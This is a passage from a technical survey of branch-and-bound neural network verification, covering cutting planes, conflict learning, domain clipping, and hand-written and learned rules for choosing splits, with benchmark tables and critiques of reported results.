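r ≥ 0, r ≥ h, r ≤ u·z, and r ≤ h − l·(1 − z).

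When z must be 0 or 1, these constraints describe ReLU exactly. The relaxation also allows fractions, and setting both z variables to 0.75 at the input (1, 0) gives the example's loose bound of 3. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds for every true on/off assignment but rules out some of these fractional points. The joint bound from the previous section, r1 + r2 ≤ x1 + 1, is a cutting plane.

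In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that leading verifiers timed out on some queries that a general MIP solver settled fairly quickly, sometimes without splitting at all. They attributed this to the solver's cutting planes, which bound propagation could not use. Their method, GCP-CROWN, gives each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split. A cut can involve the inputs, outputs and z variables of neurons in any combination of layers.

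Zhang and colleagues get the cuts from a MIP solver that runs on the CPU with its own branching switched off, while the GPU searches the branch-and-bound tree. Their verifier was the first to resolve every query in the oval20 benchmark, and it took less than five seconds per query on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

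But the MIP problem grows with the network, and on large networks the solver may not return any cuts before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, take cuts from the search tree instead. Their method is called BICCOS. Suppose the verifier has discarded a subproblem in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

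z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In general, if a discarded subproblem had the neurons in a set P on and those in a set N off, the cut is

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Such a cut may exclude inputs that the network can really receive, but only ones for which the verifier has already proved the property.

Used directly, these cuts don't help with the rest of the same tree. In the example, discarding the leaf with h1 off gives the cut z1 = 1, but every other subproblem already has h1 on. BICCOS therefore begins by growing several small trees that split neurons in different orders, and shares the cuts among them. A second tree could split h2 first. With h2 off, y is at most 2, which gives the cut z2 = 1. Applying both cuts at the root leaves only y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, which finishes the proof.

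BICCOS also tries to shorten each cut, because a cut with fewer neurons rules out more combinations. It removes the splits that improved the bound least and recalculates the bound. If the bound still proves the property, BICCOS keeps the shorter cut and tries to shorten it further. It searches the main tree level by level, since leaves near the root have fewer splits and so give shorter cuts.

Zhou and colleagues compared how many queries each method verified on three sets of image classifiers. The ceiling in the last column is an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove.

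| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The MIP solver's cuts gave no benefit on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS helped modestly. *Clip-and-Verify* reran BICCOS on its own hardware and reports that it verified 121 CIFAR-100 queries and 138 TinyImageNet queries, two and three more than β-CROWN.

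### Conflict learning

NeuralSAT reuses failed branches in the form of logic. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, adapted DPLL(T), the algorithm behind many programs that solve logical formulas combined with arithmetic. NeuralSAT represents each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable and searches for an assignment that would allow a counterexample. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, a 2024 paper that builds on NeuralSAT, describes the loop:

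1. Decide whether one undecided neuron is on or off.
2. Work out which other neurons' states now follow from the logical clauses collected so far.
3. Use bounds and linear programming to check whether a counterexample is still possible.
4. If not, find the decisions that caused the conflict and record a clause that forbids that combination.
5. Go back to an earlier decision and continue.

If no counterexample is possible with neurons 1 and 3 both off, the new clause is "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". BICCOS's cut z1 + z3 ≥ 1 expresses the same constraint, but it can tighten the numerical bound while both neurons are still undecided. The clause has no effect until one of the neurons is off, and then it forces the other on. NeuralSAT can also restart the search and keep its clauses, which lets them prune a tree that splits neurons in a different order.

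The version of NeuralSAT that its developers entered in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* relied on the commercial solver Gurobi for its linear programs. They later added parallel search. *Clip-and-Verify* reports that NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each proved 138 ACAS Xu properties, in a total of 1,317 and 281 seconds respectively. These totals compare whole programs, so they do not show how much conflict learning itself contributed.

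### Domain clipping

A bound that fails over a whole subproblem may still prove the property for part of it. In the example, CROWN's first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, so that part of the square needs no further work. Cutting it away leaves x1 between 0.5 and 1, where both neurons have inputs between −0.5 and 2. A second CROWN pass over the smaller box gives

y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4,

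which proves the claim without a single split.

*Clip-and-Verify* calls this relaxed clipping. A short formula turns each linear constraint into a new limit for each input. It sets all the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy, then solves for the remaining input. The constraints can come from output bounds, as here, or from neuron splits, which CROWN has already expressed as linear bounds in the inputs.

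The method addresses a weakness in ordinary neuron splitting. A split should also tighten the limits on other neurons, but recalculating those limits for every subproblem takes too long, so verifiers usually keep the ones they computed at the start. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while applying the stored linear bounds to the clipped box takes 0.3 seconds.

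Complete clipping is more precise. It uses the constraints directly to tighten the limits on individual neurons, instead of enclosing the remaining inputs in a box. With one constraint, it finds the exact best value of a single multiplier by sorting a list of candidate values. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

The paper illustrates the difference with two neurons whose inputs are x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and 5·x1 − x2 − 7, where x1 lies in [−1, 2] and x2 in [−2, 1]. Both neurons are unstable at first. On the branch where the first is off, relaxed clipping shrinks the box enough to prove that the second is off too, but it gives an upper limit of 2 for the first neuron's input. Complete clipping gives the correct limit of 0, which is enough to prove the property on this branch.

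On one ACAS Xu query, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. But complete clipping adds work to every subproblem, and its effect on total time varies. The next table gives total subproblems and total time for three benchmarks on which the verifier splits inputs. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural network controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used in computer systems.

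| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 seconds | 66.4 million, 98 seconds | 5.3 million, 84 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 seconds | 2.6 million, 150 seconds | 1.5 million, 169 seconds |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 seconds | 2.3 million, 1,166 seconds | 2.1 million, 2,846 seconds |

Total time is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time for each. On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by a factor of 27, but each took about 20 times as long, so total time fell by only 27%. On nn4sys, it halved the number of subproblems but made each take 3.7 times as long, so total time rose by 80%. A smaller tree can therefore take longer to search. Conversely, β-CROWN was much faster than the linear programming method despite growing a far larger tree.

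The extra work saved time overall on some very hard queries. One task was to prove that a neural network controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large range of states. The drone's state consists of only six numbers, but α,β-CROWN without clipping reached no answer in three days. Relaxed clipping proved the property in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping did so in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger range of states, only complete clipping finished within three days.

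On image classifiers, adding clipping to BICCOS also increased the number of proofs, from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. To limit computation, the verifier applies complete clipping only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the output bound. On TinyImageNet, queries took an average of 16.2 seconds and 388 subproblems when the verifier tightened 10 neurons per layer, and 15.1 seconds and 342 subproblems when it tightened 20. Tightening every unstable neuron reduced the number of subproblems further, to 278, but increased the average time to 22.7 seconds.

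## Hand-written rules for choosing the next split

A splitting rule chooses the neuron or input dimension to split at each step of branch and bound. A bad choice near the root adds a lot of work. Suppose proving a subproblem takes 1,000 leaves. If the verifier first splits a neuron that has no effect on the bound, each half still takes 1,000 leaves, so the work doubles. The same mistake lower in the tree, on a subproblem that takes two leaves, adds only two more.

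*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes the ideal rule as one that minimises the total time spent on bounding, for which the number of subproblems is often a good proxy. Choosing a split also takes time, and the hand-written rules below differ mainly in how much computation they use for each choice.

### Strong branching

The most direct approach is strong branching, a method from integer programming that tries every possible split, bounds both halves and picks the split with the best score. The score is usually the looser of the two bounds, because the verifier has to prove both halves.

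This is practical when there are few candidates. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so trying every input split means computing ten bounds. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) tested a version that used a quick, loose bound for these trials. On 20 ACAS Xu queries, this version needed about a tenth as many subproblems as a rule that always halved the longest side of the box. On the full set of 188, it settled 98.4% within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours. Tighter bounds account for part of that lead.

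Neurons are far more numerous. Deep, a CIFAR-10 network used to test β-CROWN, has 6,756 ReLU neurons. If they were all unstable, strong branching would need 13,512 bounds to choose a single split. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) calls strong branching impractical on large search spaces, and verifiers use approximations instead.

Strong branching also considers only one split at a time. In the small example, splitting h1 lowers the bound on y from 3 to 2 when h1 is off, but leaves it at 3 when h1 is on. Splitting h2 also leaves the bound at 3 in its worse half. Judged by the worse half, neither split helps, but splitting both neurons proves the claim.

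### BaBSR

BaBSR estimates the benefit of splitting each neuron without trying any of the splits. It starts from a single backward pass like CROWN's, which gives each neuron a weight w in the bound. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of its upper line, and let b be the constant in its weighted sum. For an upper bound on y, the score is

| min(s·w·b, (s − 1)·w·b) − s·l·max(w, 0) |.

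The first part is the smaller of the estimated changes in the contribution of b with the neuron off and with it on. The second part is the constant that the upper line adds to the bound, which a split would remove. The verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

In the small example, b = 0, w = 1, s = 0.5 and l = −2, so each neuron scores 1. This predicts that a split will lower the bound from 3 to 2, which is correct only when the neuron is off. Turning h1 on changes its slope from 0.5 to 1, which also changes the weights on x1 and x2. The score leaves out such effects on earlier layers, because including them would take up to two more backward passes for every neuron.

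The estimate is good enough to be useful on larger networks. On an MNIST network with 4,804 neurons, BaBSR settled more queries than a mixed-integer programming solver. On a smaller version with 1,226 neurons, it did better than the solver on easy queries but slightly worse on the hardest. Its developers suspect the scores become less accurate late in the search. The smaller network allowed at least ten times as many splits within the time limit, so more of the search happened late.

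BaBSR also did badly on small networks built so that neurons in the same layer were very similar. Fixing one such neuron as active or inactive can determine the state of several others, but BaBSR scores each neuron as if the others' bounds would stay the same.

### Filtered Smart Branching

Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses cheap scores to make a shortlist, then applies strong branching to the shortlist alone:

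1. Score every unstable neuron in one backward pass, using a modified BaBSR score and a backup score based on the upper line alone.
2. In each layer, keep the top neuron by each score.
3. Split each of these neurons in turn and bound both halves with CROWN and a similar fast method.
4. Choose the neuron whose worse half has the best bound.

The Deep network has five ReLU layers, so the shortlist has at most ten neurons and step 3 covers at most 20 subproblems, compared with 13,512 for full strong branching.

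FSB's developers compared it with BaBSR's rule on three CIFAR-10 networks, using the same bounding method for both. They ran 100 queries on each network with a limit of one hour per query, and counted each timeout as one hour in the average times.

| Network | BaBSR: time, subproblems, timeouts | FSB: time, subproblems, timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 823 seconds, 146,700, 20% | 546 seconds, 85,434, 12% |
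| Wide | 524 seconds, 67,496, 11% | 247 seconds, 20,324, 6% |
| Deep | 234 seconds, 15,443, 4% | 32 seconds, 1,702, 0% |

Choosing splits took negligible time compared with computing bounds. FSB reduced the number of subproblems by 42% on Base, 70% on Wide and 89% on Deep, and the average time by 34%, 53% and 86%. The modified score alone was less effective. On Deep it reduced the number of subproblems by 12% but raised the average time by 9%, because it tended to split earlier layers, which required the verifier to update the limits of more neurons. FSB became the standard rule in α,β-CROWN.

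### Pseudo-impact

Marabou gets its scores from a search for counterexamples. In a solution of the relaxed problem, a neuron with input h may have an output r that differs from ReLU(h). *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) defines the neuron's error as the smaller of r − h and r, which is zero only if r = ReLU(h). In the small example, the relaxation allows both outputs to be 1.5 at the input (1, 0), where the true value is 1, so each neuron has an error of 0.5. If the errors of all the neurons add up to zero, the solution is a real counterexample.

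To reduce this sum, Marabou guesses whether each neuron is on or off and solves a linear program to minimise the total error for those guesses. It then flips the guess for one randomly chosen neuron and solves again. The size of the change in the minimum, Δ, indicates how much that neuron matters. After each flip, Marabou updates the neuron's pseudo-impact, PI:

new PI = γ·(old PI) + (1 − γ)·Δ.

In the experiments γ was 0.5, so recent flips counted most. When Marabou has to split, it chooses the neuron with the largest pseudo-impact. A large change in the total error helps in either direction, because a decrease brings the search closer to a counterexample and an increase brings it closer to a proof.

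The scores take almost no extra computation, because the search solves the linear programs anyway. But every score starts at zero, so Marabou uses a fixed order near the root, where the choice of split matters most.

Given one hour per query, Marabou settled 730 of 990 queries with pseudo-impact and 711 with an older rule that estimates how many limits a split would tighten. The older rule was better on some networks, and running the two versions in parallel settled 742. The error-reducing search made a much larger difference, as Marabou settled only 463 queries with the older rule when the search was turned off. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, 2024) describes a later version that still chooses splits by their estimated impact on this error.

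### Lookahead branching

In July 2026, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* extended trial splits to a second level. Its method works in four steps:

1. Preselect a few unstable neurons with a cheap score.
2. Split each candidate, then use an ordinary rule to choose a second neuron to split in each half.
3. Run bound propagation after every trial split and score the four resulting subproblems.
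4. Combine the scores, undo the trial splits and make the best first split for real.

FSB is a special case that looks one level ahead at every split, while the new method looks two levels ahead but only near the root. In Marabou, it considers ten candidates at each split in the top five levels of the tree. Each candidate needs six rounds of bound propagation, two for the first level and four for the second, so choosing a split takes 60 rounds. Below those five levels, Marabou returns to BaBSR or pseudo-impact. In α,β-CROWN, the method considers 15 candidates for the first five rounds of splitting before switching to FSB.

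Marabou scores a trial split by how many other neurons it settles. If it settles a neurons in one half and b in the other, the score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that settles nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. One that settles five in each scores 25/11, or about 2.3. The balanced split scores higher, although both settle ten in total, because the verifier has to finish both halves. With two levels, Marabou counts settled neurons only in the last four subproblems and applies the formula twice, first to each pair and then to the two results. The version in α,β-CROWN instead measures changes in the neurons' ranges and gives the second level half weight.

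#### Reusing settled neurons

Trial splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole subproblem. Suppose Marabou tries splitting neuron 1 and finds that the input to neuron 2 is at least 0.1 when neuron 1 is off and at least 0.3 when it is on. Every input belongs to one half or the other, so neuron 2 is always on. Marabou can keep this result even if it then splits a different neuron. On the nn4sys benchmark, reusing such results cut the average time from 148 to 115 seconds but did not solve any more queries.

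The paper does not reuse settled neurons in α,β-CROWN, on the grounds that this would be unsound with CROWN or α-CROWN. According to the paper, these methods can give looser bounds after a neuron's range narrows. For example, CROWN normally gives the lower line a slope of 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise. If a split narrows a range from [−2, 3] to [−2, 1], the slope drops from 1 to 0, and at h = 1 the lower line falls from 1 to 0. This can loosen the limits on later neurons, so the paper's theorem that lookahead never loosens a limit no longer holds.

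However, a looser limit is still valid. If valid limits in both halves show that a neuron is on, it is on for the whole subproblem, whichever method produced the limits. The verifier could also keep the old limit whenever the new one is looser. Looser limits might therefore make reuse less helpful with α-CROWN, but they are no reason to expect false proofs.

#### Results in the two verifiers

The next table shows how many queries Marabou settled within 30 minutes per query. The NAP benchmark defines each input set by which neurons are on or off.

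| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| nn4sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |
| Total | 2,355 | 1,192 | 1,228 | 1,174 | 1,201 |

The paper's headline figure of 57% more solved queries comes from the rise from 30 to 47 on NAP. Across all the benchmarks, the gain was 3% with BaBSR and 2% with pseudo-impact. The NAP result also depends heavily on the settings. Using lookahead in the top five levels solved 47 queries, but using it in the top four or six solved only 36, and using it in the top ten solved 45. Nothing in the method explains such jumps, so a different set of queries might show a smaller gain.

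Lookahead helps mainly on hard queries. On one easy NAP query, it increased Marabou's time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent on trial splits. On a hard nn4sys query, trial splits took 7 seconds, but lookahead cut the total time from 538 to 66 seconds.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead settled 619 of 1,072 image classification queries, compared with 617 for FSB. Only 411 of FSB's 617 were proofs that required branch and bound, so the splitting rule could make little difference to the rest. On queries proved by branch and bound, the paper reports average speedups of about 15 to 24%, depending on the network, but its average times imply reductions of 8 to 22%. The figures could differ because the paper averaged each query's speedup, but it doesn't explain how it calculated them.

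The gains are probably smaller in α,β-CROWN than in Marabou because FSB already tests its shortlist with trial splits. Lookahead adds only a second level of trial splits to FSB, and only for the first few rounds, whereas in Marabou it replaces rules that make no trial splits. A wasted split may also matter less in α,β-CROWN, which can bound many subproblems at once on a GPU, while Marabou ran on four CPU cores. The comparison is rough because the two tools ran on different queries.

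### Counterexample-guided branching

When a bound fails to prove a property, the bound calculation also gives an input where the relaxed network violates that property. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses this input to choose the next split. Its method, DRG-BaB, finds this input by setting each coordinate to whichever end of its range makes the linear bound worst, which needs no extra optimisation. It then runs the real network on that input. If the property fails there too, the input is a real counterexample. Otherwise the failure comes from the relaxation, and DRG-BaB looks for the neurons responsible.

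A neuron's score is the size of its weight in the bound multiplied by the gap between its upper line and its true output at that input. In the small example, the bound is y ≤ x1 + 2, which is worst at x1 = 1. The bound does not depend on x2, so the method sets x2 to the lower end of its range, −1. At (1, −1), h1 is 0 and h2 is 2. The upper line is 1 too high for h1 and exact for h2, so the method splits h1. BaBSR gives the two neurons equal scores.

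This can also favour a neuron with a narrower range. In an example from the paper, neuron A's input ranges over [−2, 18] and neuron B's over [−4, 4]. At the chosen input, A's input is 8 and its upper line is 1 too high, while B's input is 0 and its upper line is 2 too high. If their weights are equal, splitting B removes the larger error.

DRG-BaB ignores errors from lower lines, which α-CROWN already tunes. A version that also counted those errors needed an average of 43,855 branches on the Base queries that both versions solved, compared with 578 for DRG-BaB.

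Li and colleagues added the rule to α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB. The table gives the mean number of branches and the mean time per query.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699, 9.8 seconds | 8, 7.1 seconds | 6, 10.3 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533, 25.2 seconds | 52,884, 30.9 seconds | 19,768, 19.6 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474, 40.7 seconds | 48,757, 29.4 seconds | 34,936, 26.1 seconds |
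| MNIST ConvBig | 911, 8.5 seconds | 996, 9.6 seconds | 651, 8.4 seconds |

FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and had the lowest mean time on three. DRG-BaB had the lowest median time on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but a few hard queries raised its mean. On Wide, DRG-BaB's mean time was higher than BaBSR's, even though it was at least as fast on 93% of queries. Trial splits seem to be worth the extra computation mainly on the hardest queries, where a poor choice has the most subproblems below it.

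### Pattern-aligned branching

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) uses an input to the real network to guide its choice of splits. It searches for the input with the smallest margin by writing each unstable neuron's input as h = p − q, where p and q are non-negative and p·q = 0. At least one of the two must then be zero, so p is exactly ReLU(h), and any solution describes a real run of the network, up to a small numerical tolerance. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but the pattern of on and off neurons there suggests where the true minimum lies.

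E-Globe favours splits that lead towards this pattern. Its score is

FSB score + λ·(share of unstable neurons whose states match the pattern),

where λ controls the weight of the match.

The researchers tested this rule on one hard CIFAR-10 query for a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The proven lower limit on the margin rose faster than with FSB, most clearly after about 200 rounds of splitting. λ = 0.1 worked best. They plotted progress by round, which leaves out the time spent finding the pattern. One query is too few to show that the rule generally beats FSB, or that it saves time overall.

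## Learning where to split

A learned splitting rule replaces a hand-written score with a model trained on earlier searches, and leaves the rest of branch and bound unchanged. The model takes a description of the current subproblem and scores the candidate neurons, and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score.

A bad choice can make the search much longer, but it can't produce a false proof. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, the two halves of a ReLU split cover every possible input to that neuron, so for any choice of neuron, proving the property on both halves proves it for the original subproblem. The verifier discards a subproblem only when a valid bound proves the property there. The model plays no part in calculating that bound, so nobody needs to verify the model itself. The search also remains complete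 if the verifier splits only neurons that are still unstable, since each split then leaves fewer of them.

### Prediction or sequential decision

The simpler approach treats each split as a separate prediction. Strong branching tries every split and bounds both halves, which is too slow during a search, but researchers can run it in advance and record its results. They then train a model to predict from a subproblem's description which neuron strong branching would choose.

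Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, label each trial split with its relative improvement. Let p be the lower bound on the margin before the split, which is negative if the subproblem is still open, and let a and b be the bounds on the two halves. The improvement is

m = (min(a, 0) + min(b, 0) − 2p) / (−2p).

The score m is 0 if the split improves neither half's bound and 1 if it proves both halves. In the small example, the claim y ≤ 2.5 has a margin of 2.5 − y, so the first bound of y ≤ 3 gives p = −0.5. Splitting h1 proves one half and leaves the other at −0.5, so m = 0.5. A score based only on the worse half would be 0.

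A model that imitates strong branching shares its main weakness of looking only one split ahead. Reinforcement learning instead treats the search as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current subproblem, and an action is the choice of a neuron to split. The verifier splits that neuron and computes new bounds, which determine the next state. The reward depends on how much work the search takes. Training data come from searches guided by the model itself or by hand-written rules. Thousands of splits may separate an early choice from its consequences, so it is hard to tell which choices were good.

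### Imitating strong branching with a graph network

Lu and Kumar used a graph neural network, which stores a list of numbers for each node in a graph and updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. The graph is the network being verified. Each input, hidden neuron and output is a node, and each connection is an edge labelled with its weight. The small example would have five nodes and six edges.

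An unstable neuron's features include its limits l and u, its constant term, and the height of its upper line at zero, −l·u/(u − l). They also include the neuron's values in the solution of the linear program that bounds the output, and the dual values, which measure how strongly each constraint affects that bound. The model then works as follows:

1. Give every node a list of 64 zeros.
2. Update the lists layer by layer from the inputs to the output, combining each neuron's features with the weighted lists of the layer before.
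3. Update them again from the output back to the inputs, using the layer after.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Convert each candidate neuron's list into a score with a small network, and split the neuron with the highest score.

The forward pass follows the order in which the verifier computes bounds, so it can capture how loose each neuron's relaxation is. The backward pass carries information about how a split would affect later layers. An unstable neuron passes on its neighbours' information in proportion to the slope u/(u − l), while a neuron that is always off blocks it. All neurons share the same update functions, so the model can run on a network of any size.

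Lu and Kumar collected training data from CIFAR-10 queries on the network called Base. A typical subproblem had about 1,300 unstable neurons, and they tried about 140 of them, including those that BaBSR ranked highest and a random sample from every layer. They sorted these candidates into ten classes by improvement and trained the model to rank higher classes above lower ones. This avoids teaching the model an order among neurons that are about equally good.

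If the model's choice improves the bound by less than 0.2 on the scale above, the verifier uses BaBSR's choice instead. Without this fallback, one mistake can lead to many more, because the two new subproblems are much like the old one and the model is likely to fail on them too. In a version with online learning, the verifier also takes a small step of training on the model each time it falls back on BaBSR.

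Lu and Kumar compared the model with BaBSR and a MIP solver. They graded the Base queries by how long BaBSR took on them. Wide has more neurons per layer than Base, and Deep has more layers. The table gives the average time over all queries and the average number of branches over the queries that every method solved.

| Queries | BaBSR | MIP solver | Graph network | With online learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
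| Base, easy (467) | 545 seconds, 579 branches | 1,499 seconds | 273 seconds, 286 branches | 209 seconds, 253 branches |
| Base, medium (773) | 1,370 seconds, 1,405 branches | 2,241 seconds | 592 seconds, 583 branches | 556 seconds, 502 branches |
| Base, hard (426) | 3,128 seconds, 2,494 branches | 2,251 seconds | 1,577 seconds, 995 branches | 1,369 seconds, 814 branches |
| Wide (300) | 4,137 seconds, 843 branches | 5,855 seconds | 2,368 seconds, 387 branches | 2,179 seconds, 354 branches |
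| Deep (250) | 4,016 seconds, 417 branches | 5,426 seconds | 2,309 seconds, 209 branches | 2,220 seconds, 199 branches |

The graph network used 50 to 60% fewer branches than BaBSR and 42 to 57% less time. It was not trained on the Wide and Deep networks, but its gains there were nearly as large as on Base.

The choice of queries probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Lu and Kumar used BaBSR to find the size of pixel change at which each query became difficult, and other rules will tend to look better on queries chosen because BaBSR struggles with them. The same choice makes the model look worse on timeouts. BaBSR settled all the Wide and Deep queries, while the graph network without online learning ran out of time on 13% of the Wide queries and 5% of the Deep ones. A rule that halves the average time can therefore still time out on queries that the older rule settles.

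### Why trial splits replaced the graph network

Two years later, *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* compared the graph network with FSB, which tries splitting each neuron on a shortlist. The paper retrained the graph network for a new GPU bounding method and left out online learning. On Base, Wide and Deep, the graph network averaged 634, 275 and 88 seconds per query, which was 23%, 48% and 62% less than BaBSR. FSB took 14%, 10% and 63% less time than the graph network, needed 8%, 20% and 57% fewer subproblems, and requires no training.

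Faster bounding explains much of this reversal. In 2019, each trial split required two linear programs at about 0.7 seconds each, so it made sense to predict the result of a trial instead of running it. On a GPU, a trial takes a small fraction of that time. FSB tries at most ten neurons on Deep and bounds each half by two fast methods, for at most 40 output bounds. If the limits on inner neurons stay fixed during the trials, computing these bounds takes about as much arithmetic as running the network 40 times. The graph network makes four passes with 64 numbers per neuron, which takes about as much arithmetic as 256 runs, so by this rough count, predicting the best split takes more computation than testing a good shortlist.

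Neither overhead mattered much in that comparison, because the verifier recomputed thousands of inner limits after each split. Verifiers that compute those limits only once, at the root, do much less computation on each subproblem, so the model's overhead would be a larger share of the total.

FSB was still the standard rule in α,β-CROWN in July 2026, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*. The paper suggests using a learned model to shortlist neurons and trial splits to choose among them. The model would then only need to rank a good neuron in its top ten or so.

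### Reinforcement learning in Marabou

In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the narrower problem of answering many related queries about the same network. For example, an engineer might check one controller under hundreds of conditions. An ordinary verifier starts each search from scratch.

One method adds a trained agent to Marabou to choose splits. The agent's state includes each neuron's limits, whether the neuron is on, off or undecided, and its scores under three hand-written rules. The rules are BaBSR; polarity, which favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero; and a third that measures how far the neuron's output in the relaxed solution is from its correct value. The state also includes the number of undecided neurons, the depth in the tree and the number of splits so far.

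An action selects a neuron to split and the half to explore first. A proof must cover both halves, so the order matters mainly when one half contains a counterexample.

The agent receives a penalty for each split once the search below it has finished. If k neurons were undecided before the split, the tree below could contain up to 2^k − 1 splits, and the reward is

R = −(actual number of splits) / (2^k − 1).

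In the small example, splitting h1 leads to two splits in total out of a possible three, so the reward for that choice is −2/3. Swisa and Katz chose this formula after finding that a fixed penalty of −1 per split did not guide the agent well enough.

The formula works poorly near the root. With 50 undecided neurons, even a choice that leads to a subtree of a million splits gets a penalty of only about one billionth, almost the same as a perfect choice. The agent has to learn the effect of such a choice from the penalties on later splits, but the discount factor of 0.9 reduces the weight of a penalty 20 steps later to about 12%.

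The agent learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. In the variant used here, Double DQN, each training step moves Q(s, a) towards

R + 0.9·Q′(s′, a*),

where s′ is the next state, a* is the action that Q rates highest there, and Q′ is an older copy of Q. Using two copies makes training more stable.

Training by trial and error alone took a great deal of computation and did not speed up verification. Swisa and Katz therefore first ran Marabou with its hand-written rules and recorded every split as a demonstration. The agent learned from these demonstrations for the first 5,000 steps, with an extra loss term that pushed the demonstrated split's score above the others. It then made its own choices for 40,000 steps while the weight of that term gradually fell. Training took about two hours per agent.

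One agent trained on four ACAS Xu safety properties across all 45 networks, and another on robustness queries for a single ACAS Xu network. Each used about 5% of its queries for training. Each remaining query had a limit of one hour on one CPU, and timeouts counted as an hour in the averages.

| Rule | Safety: settled out of 170 | Safety: average time | Robustness: settled out of 2,970 | Robustness: average time |
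|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 seconds | 2,848 | 328 seconds |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 seconds | 2,826 | 349 seconds |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 seconds | 2,794 | 377 seconds |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 seconds | 2,407 | 750 seconds |

The paper reports time savings of 5.88% to 56.20%. The higher figure is relative to pseudo-impact, which did much worse than the other rules here. Compared with polarity, the fastest hand-written rule in both tests, the agent saved 10% on the safety queries and 6% on the robustness queries. It settled only two more safety queries than BaBSR.

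All four rules used pseudo-impact for the first three levels of the tree, so that the test would compare only their later choices. The results therefore don't show whether the agent could choose well near the root, where a bad split adds the most work.

*Verifying neural networks with reinforcement learning*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen, is another paper on the subject. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists it as accepted for NeurIPS 2026. Duong and Nguyen also develop NeuralSAT, the verifier that learns from conflicts.

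### Searching the tree in a different order

A verifier also has to choose which open subproblem to work on next. The order should make little difference if the property holds, because the verifier has to close every subproblem anyway. But if the property is false, reaching a subproblem that contains a counterexample can end the search early.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, chose the order with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that concentrates on promising branches but still samples the others. Their verifier, ABONN, keeps an existing rule for choosing neurons and needs no training in advance. It gives each open subproblem the score

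λ·(depth / K) + (1 − λ)·(p / p_min),

where K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the subproblem's negative bound on the margin, and p_min is the lowest such bound. A very negative bound suggests a counterexample. So does a bound that is still negative after many splits, since the relaxation error has become smaller by then. With their setting of λ = 0.5, however, a depth of 20 in a network of 4,852 neurons adds only 0.002 to the score, so the bound dominates.

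ABONN starts at the root and moves down the tree. At each split, it chooses the half with the larger value of

R + c·√(2 ln N / n),

where R is the best score found in that half, N is the number of subproblems explored below the split, n is the number explored in that half, and c is a constant. The second term grows when ABONN neglects one half, which eventually sends it back there.

Fukuda and colleagues compared ABONN with α,β-CROWN and with a breadth-first search, which handles subproblems in the order they arise. Each query had a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

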